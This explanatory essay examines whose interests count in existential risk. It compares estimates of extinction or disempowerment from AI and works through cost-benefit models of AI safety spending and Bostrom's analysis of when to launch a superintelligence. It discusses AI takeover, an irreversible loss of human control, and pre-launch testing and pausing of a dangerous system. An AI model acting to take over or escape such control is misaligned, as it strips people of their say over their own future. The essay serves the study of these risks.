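# Who is harmed by existential risk and whose interests should count

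## What an existential risk is and whom it could affect

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that such an event would be terrible, but people disagree much more about whom it would be terrible for, and the answer affects how much a society should give up to make the event less likely. Someone who counts everyone who could live later, as well as the roughly eight billion people alive today, has far more lives to protect than someone who counts only the living, and may reach a different decision about the same technology.

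Natural hazards pose little danger on this scale. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers from humans' survival for around 200,000 years that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 14,000 per year. There is no record of comparable length for nuclear weapons, which are about eighty years old, or for technologies that nobody has built yet. Much of the current argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

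### Two definitions and three outcomes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, where an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and calls that destruction an existential catastrophe.

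Both definitions require the harm to be permanent. A pandemic that killed half of all people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. "Potential" is harder to interpret, because it refers to the good future that humanity could otherwise have had, and people disagree about which futures are good. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) criticise the field for tying the concept to one contested picture, a technologically advanced future with enormous numbers of flourishing and perhaps posthuman lives. A reader who rejects that picture can still call extinction an existential catastrophe, but when people survive, saying what they have lost requires some view of the good future. Bostrom's wording also leaves room for AI systems as humanity's heirs, since thriving machines might themselves be intelligent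 life that originated on Earth.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that discussions of AI often conflate. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it, though they may still be healthy and even rich.

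Each outcome needs its own evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people on remote islands, in high mountains and at polar stations would all die, and why nobody could intervene or adapt in time. Disempowerment may not need a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back. One outcome can also lead to another. A population that has lost the ability to have children is not yet extinct, but it could die out without anyone dying early. This is unlikely, but it shows that extinction does not require mass killing.

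### Whose interests might be at stake

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024) projects a world population of about 8.3 billion for 2026, with roughly 132 million births and 62 million deaths a year. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that about 117 billion humans have ever lived, of whom about 7% are alive now.

Living people are the clearest case, since an existential catastrophe could take their lives, their health or their say over their own future. The phrase "future generations" covers people in very different positions. Some will be born whatever we choose, while others are possible people, who will exist only if we choose one way and not another. When one of the options could end in extinction, nearly everyone in the future is a possible person, except children born before the catastrophe could happen.

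The dead outnumber the living by about thirteen to one. They can no longer feel pain, but many of them worked for things they expected to outlast them, such as a science, a faith or a family line, and extinction would end those things. Philosophers dispute whether this could harm the dead.

How a catastrophe would affect animals depends largely on its cause. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. A disease that killed only humans would end that practice and leave wild animals more room, whereas an AI system that covered the planet with machinery could kill the wild animals as well. AI systems count among those affected only if some of them have experiences or interests of their own, which nobody has established. If some do, a decision to delay, alter or shut down such systems affects them too.

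### What it takes to be harmed

On the usual comparative account, an event harms a person if it makes their life as a whole go worse than it would have gone otherwise. The size of the harm is *w*₀ − *w*₁, where *w*₀ is how well the person's life goes if the event does not happen and *w*₁ is how well it goes if it does.

Suppose a catastrophe painlessly kills a 40-year-old woman in her sleep, and she would otherwise have lived to 80. She loses forty years of life, and if those years would have been good, the catastrophe has harmed her. This is true even though she isn't alive afterwards to regret the loss, because the comparison is between a longer and a shorter life of the same person. For someone who never lives, one side of the comparison contains no life, so *w*₁ has no obvious value.

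Extinction would cut short the lives of everyone alive at the time, but it would have no later victims, because nobody would be born afterwards to live in ruins or inherit a poisoned planet. By contrast, if people survived a collapse that left 100 million of them in permanent poverty, every later century would contain people who lived in that poverty. It is less clear whether the collapse would have made those later people worse off. A disaster of that size would also change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so most of them would never have existed without it (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). But they would still exist, and their lives could go badly.

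"Who is harmed?" and "what makes the outcome bad?" are separate questions, though they sometimes have the same answer. They do on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, so a full list of victims may leave out most of what is bad about extinction. Carl Sagan made this argument about nuclear war in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), writing that a count of the dead alone "conceals its full impact" because the war would also endanger all of humanity's descendants.

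Bostrom and Ord define an existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, which does not belong to any particular people. Someone can therefore accept their definitions and still hold that such a catastrophe is bad only because of what it does to the eight billion people who go through it. Even on this person-affecting view, extinction would be a larger harm than any war or plague has caused, because everyone alive would die.

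### What the estimates of AI risk measure

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe refer to different outcomes. Many surveys borrow a question from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of the 1,321 researchers who received that wording and of 241 language models asked the same question in November 2026. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people in the field, answered a similar question about the likelihood of such an outcome by a given date.

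Individuals have also given their own figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted one in September 2026, and Shendruk (2026) quotes it in full in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an older one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the chance of extinction from all causes combined.

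| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Same question as the 2023 researchers | None | Median 10%, mean 10.2% |
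| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, as quoted in 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | None | 10–25% |
| Metaculus users, August 2026 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 2% |

Only the rows for Hubinger and Metaculus concern everyone dying. The others include outcomes that many or all people would survive, so the researchers' 5% is not the chance that AI kills everyone. One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in that period. Only the 46% appears in the list of experts' figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%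 and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that such figures are hard to compare, because many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, without attaching a number, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

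Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and gave the 10% figure for a future without proper safeguards. Some estimates are higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at above 80% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, at above 95%, with no timeframe for either.

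The result depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the 2023 question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event, like the summit attendees, are presumably more worried than most. The 2023 researchers are a broader group, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The language models agreed with one another far more closely, but Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, including expert polls, so they add little independent evidence.

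Wording had a limited effect on answers in the 2023 survey. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports a median of 5% for three wordings of the question and 10% for a fourth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the more basic objection that questions framed around extinction promote the concern they are supposed to measure. An open question avoids this problem. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential threats were not their main worry. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

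These numbers are best read as degrees of belief held by people who disagree, since none comes from a record of past cases, as a figure for car accidents would. Shendruk objects that a precise percentage lends authority to a guess. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) goes further in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and argues that existing systems come nowhere near the self-sustaining improvement that runaway scenarios require. If that is right, it weakens estimates that depend on a runaway, but has less effect on those that include human misuse or a gradual handover of decisions, since neither requires a system that redesigns itself. The estimates show that many informed people take the risk seriously, but they are too imprecise to decide between two launch dates.

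### An invented decision

Suppose that a single authority can decide when to launch a superintelligence, and that the 8.2 billion people alive have an average of 40 years left to live. Suppose also that launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that launching in five years has an 8% chance because researchers will have had time to make the system safer.

These figures are assumed for illustration. The 10% resembles some of the estimates above, but no survey supports the 8%, and nobody knows how much five years would reduce the risk. The case also leaves out rival developers, collapse and disempowerment, all of which a real authority would have to consider. With the forecast held fixed, the answer can change only if we change whose interests count or what we assume about the benefits of a successful launch.

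Even in this simple case, the people affected depend on the launch date. At current rates, about 310 million people die during the five-year wait, before they could benefit from a successful launch, and about 660 million are born. A failed early launch would prevent almost all of those births, while a failed late launch would kill the children before they turned five. On the comparative account, only the late failure harms them, although either failure would also prevent every generation after theirs.

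## Valuing lower risk for people alive today

Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% would save, on average, 164 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. To judge whether that is worth a given cost, a government needs a way to compare lives with money. Governments already use one when they decide how much to spend on crash barriers, clean air and safer workplaces. The method depends only on what people alive now would pay to be safer, so it requires no view about later generations.

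### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a population will pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and that each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Because this value is based on small changes in risk, it isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow.

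Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety (stated preferences) or by observing their choices (revealed preferences). These choices include how much people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Both methods can be wrong, because workers may misjudge the dangers of a job and survey respondents don't have to pay the amount they state.

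In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, extended this reasoning to disasters that could end humanity. He argued that, given the value of life, people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks. Later authors have added estimates of the costs and probabilities.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes the most detailed case for government spending. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.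 With a world population below 9 billion, each American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, and the authors put the total at less than $400 billion to be safe. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

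Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The rest of the calculation is arithmetic:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
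- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or about $646 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if the government pays the full $400 billion at the start. It also passes if we count only the benefits to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. That leaves a benefit of about $517 billion.

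These inputs are deliberately cautious. With the values the authors prefer, each dollar spent brings more than $20 of benefit.

| Input or result | Cautious value | Preferred value | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points | × 5 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million | × 1.7 |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% | × 1.5 |
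| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion | × 12 |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | 1.6 | 20 | × 12 |

The value of life and the discount rate come from official practice, although officials disagree about what the rate should be. The cut in risk is the authors' own judgement, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two columns. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk they estimate for the decade, while 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

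Health economists often value years of life in good health instead. At $100,000 a year, the same 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. But the calculation ignores every disaster that would kill fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That would cover the biological part of the package without relying on any forecast of extinction.

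### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones considers only the risk from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the simplest version of his argument, he values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, so they should pay less if the money would remove only part of it.

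Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people and businesses cut back activity. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. But the comparison shows that a rich society will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of death well below 1%, at least when the deaths have already begun.

His model then asks how much to spend when spending works imperfectly. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and faces a single moment of danger at the end of a period of some years. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar of consumption given up costs as much well-being as the extra chance of survival brings. Jones writes this condition as

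*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *V* = 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For the full model Jones assumes that the danger comes in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts this more simply: a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger comes. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

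| Assumption changed | Share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
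| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

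The baseline recommendation seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but it would lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost.

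If both are measured in years, the baseline inputs justify spending only when the initial risk is above roughly 2.4%, so they justify none on a 1% risk. The 15.8% figure then applies to a 10% risk, and the 8.3% figure to a 5% risk. The simulations use the same equation, so most of them would also justify no spending when the risk is 2% or less. Jones's broader conclusion therefore still holds for someone who accepts the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as a risk of death in the next decade, although the survey's question was broader than that.

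### Actual spending on AI safety

In January 2026 Jones was still recommending spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (interview in Gilson 2026). Charities and foundations spend far less. The grants listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

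According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and AI companies also pay for their own safety research. But even five times the expected philanthropic total would be about 3% of what Jones recommends. His minimum would roughly match the $285.9 billion that, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), investors put into private AI ventures in the United States in 2025.

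Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That money would be spread across all charitable causes, and only a fraction would go to AI safety.

Whether the world underspends on AI safety depends on which calculation one uses. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI over a decade, or $1 billion a year. When they wrote, they estimated worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, but the philanthropic total expected for 2026 exceeds $1 billion. Their calculation therefore supports spending at about the present level. Justifying hundreds of billions would require something like Jones's model with a high estimate of the risk.

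### Applying small-risk values to extinction

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wage studies of small risks, typically around 1 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is fairly close to that range. The 1% risk in Jones's example is a hundred times larger than the typical risk in those studies.

In the invented launch decision, waiting five years cuts everyone's risk of death by two percentage points. At $14.2 million per life, that would be worth $284,000 to each American, more than three years of GDP per person. Many people could not pay that much, however highly they valued their lives. Willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the reduction in risk, because each further dollar comes out of more important spending, such as food and housing. Jones's model allows for this by making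 sacrifices more painful as consumption falls. An authority that simply multiplied the official figure by the change in risk, however, would be using it far outside the range where anyone has measured it. The $284,000 also leaves out what people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. For the people who die, extinction could be worse than an ordinary death, because they would also lose their children and everything they worked for. It could be less bad in one respect, because nobody would be left to mourn. Wage studies don't resolve this, because a worker who takes a dangerous job expects family and country to survive. Lashkari also lists catastrophes in which nobody has to die, such as an extreme concentration of power.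 The value of a statistical life only prices the risk of death, so using it misses most of the harm of permanent disempowerment.

Spending on asteroids suggests that voters and governments value reducing extinction risk less than the method implies. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the risk of a devastating impact over ten years, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. Her estimate treats an impact that destroys one American city as though it killed the whole population. Excluding those smaller impacts raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

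Chevalier offers two explanations for low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. If the second explanation is right, low spending is a mistake that cost-benefit analysis could help to correct. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. Her main doubt is whether governments will do it.

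### Whether the money would work

Every figure so far depends on how much each dollar spent reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a vast number of worlds that match everything we know about ours and differ only in what we are unsure of. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar, but they are appealing to plausibility. A reader who finds 1 in 5,000 more plausible would conclude that the package costs more than it is worth on the cautious inputs, where it breaks even at about 1 in 1,600.

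The AI part alone would have to reduce risk by much less to be worth funding. It costs at most $10 billion, so on the cautious inputs it would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A modest programme of AI safety research is therefore easy to justify by its benefits to Americans alone, unless the research is almost useless.

Jones assumes much weaker returns than Shulman and Thornley. In his baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, cuts risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut risk by 0.1 points, which is about thirty times as much per dollar. The two calculations cover different risks, and the first few billion dollars spent on a neglected problem probably achieve more than the last few trillion. But neither estimate comes from measured results, and the gap between them matters more than whether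 a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

Spending on AI safety could even increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Research meant to make AI systems controllable can also make them more useful, and so speed up their development. Jones's simulations include cases where spending has no effect, but none where it does harm. Lashkari doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to build AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development.

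Estimates for particular measures would be more useful than one figure for the whole field. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a rule that moves computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research. In the model, the rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial danger is higher. The size of the effect depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces knowledge and how much that knowledge lowers the danger. No experiment has yet established either of these, but researchers can use such a model to identify what they would have to measure.

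### Foreigners and cheaper ways to save lives

A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. Shulman and Thornley count 181,500 of these lives, less than 4%, in their main calculation, because it is about what the US government should do for its own citizens. They see the omission as another reason to think their result is cautious, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it set a price on carbon emissions.

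Including foreigners raises a separate problem, because the value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones. A worldwide sum on this basis would give a poor person's death far less weight than a rich person's. An authority acting for everyone could avoid this by using a single value, but that value would no longer reflect what each person would pay to reduce their risk.

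Countries could also share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries. But each country benefits from the others' spending whether or not it contributes. Chevalier expects this free-rider problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because a country that holds back its AI industry gives up immediate income, and its rivals may respond by speeding up.

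Some citizens would pay to protect strangers or later generations even if they gained nothing themselves. Shulman and Thornley would count that willingness too, since it is a preference of people alive today. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges that could help survivors rebuild, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Living people would still make the decision, and this approach requires less of voters than a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelming.

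Once foreign lives count, however, catastrophe prevention has to compete with ordinary aid. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life saved worldwide. With their preferred 0.5-point cut, the worldwide figure falls to $16,000, which is still three times GiveWell's estimate and much less certain.

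Defenders of the package can reply that no health programme could spend $400 billion and still save a life for every $5,000, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. They can also say that a government choosing between domestic safety rules should compare the package with those rules, many of which cost more per life saved. Both replies are fair, but neither applies to a donor who can give the next million dollars to any cause. For that donor, the AI part of the package looks much better than the whole. If $10 billion of AI safety work lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, it would save 2 million lives in expectation, also at $5,000 each.

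## Comparing the risk of an early launch with the cost of waiting

The case for caution so far includes what people would pay for a lower risk of death but leaves out what they lose by waiting. A safe superintelligence might find treatments for ageing and the diseases that kill most people. Anyone who dies while the launch is delayed misses the chance of being treated. If only people alive today count, this loss can be large enough to justify a considerable risk that the launch kills everyone.

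*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Bostrom compares AI development to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for the people in it. The paper considers only people who already exist, which is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work based the case for caution on the enormous number of possible future lives.

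### Launching now or never

Suppose that an authority must either launch immediately or give up superintelligence for good. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year without it, and *m*₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch. If a person's yearly chance of death stays constant at *m*, they live another 1/*m* years on average, so a rate of 2.5% means 40 more years. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for the quality of life before and after the launch. Never launching then gives *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, which is more whenever

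*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, for example, but they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If those years were no better than life today, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

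| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure means only that a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, which is slightly more than 40. It doesn't mean that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable. The figures for a 60-year life expectancy are more telling, because a gain of only 20 years is enough to offset a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. But they apply only if the alternative is never building superintelligence, which hardly anyone defends. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, seem to Bostrom to favour building it eventually.

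### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk over time, the authority has to choose a date. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by the same fraction every year, so that after *t* years it is *P*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The expected remaining years of life are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the length of life that follows.

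Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of a failed launch by more than people's risk of dying in the meantime. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is almost 19%, so an authority that cared only about the average lifespan of living people would launch despite that chance of killing them all.

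*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research makes little difference, people gain almost nothing by waiting, and if it works very quickly, they don't have to wait long.

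### Impatience and fear of losing everything

Most people care more about the next ten years of their lives than about ten years in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, that limit rises to 72%. Impatience makes a person care less about living for centuries, but it also makes them keener to start a much better life soon.

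People may also value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this by making the value of a life of *x* years proportional to *x*^0.74, so that value grows more slowly than length. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and quality of life doubles after launch, this change raises the best delay from zero to 4.4 years. The authority would then launch at a risk of 48%.

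That is still a mild aversion to risk. Without discounting, a person with this attitude and 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse. The exponent comes from health economics, which deals with lives of ordinary length, and applying it to lives of 1,400 years is a guess.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model, which separates the time spent developing a superintelligence from any pause before deploying it. During development, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the real system exists, they can watch how it fails under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He therefore assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system becomes available and 25% a year for the following year. In one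 scenario, the rate is then 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

If the system is available today, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down. The results therefore follow almost entirely from his assumed schedule, which nobody has yet been able to check against a real superintelligence.

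The same assumption favours faster development. If the system would normally take five years to build and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is dangerous if the pause never happens, because an authority that hurried development would then have given up years of safety research for nothing. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so a pause of more than a year would need an agreement between competitors or pressure from governments.

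An authority could use a rule based on test results, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's version, the initial risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The authority launches early if the system keeps passing and continues the safety work if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge ignore bad results.

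### Solving the invented decision

In the hypothetical decision, launching now has a 10% risk of killing everyone, and launching in five years has an 8% risk. Under Bostrom's assumptions, launching now gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years of life. If the authority waits, people live an average of 4.7 years before the launch, and 88.25% of them survive until then. Waiting therefore gives 4.7 + 0.8825 × 0.92 × 1,400 = 1,141 expected years, over a century less than launching now.

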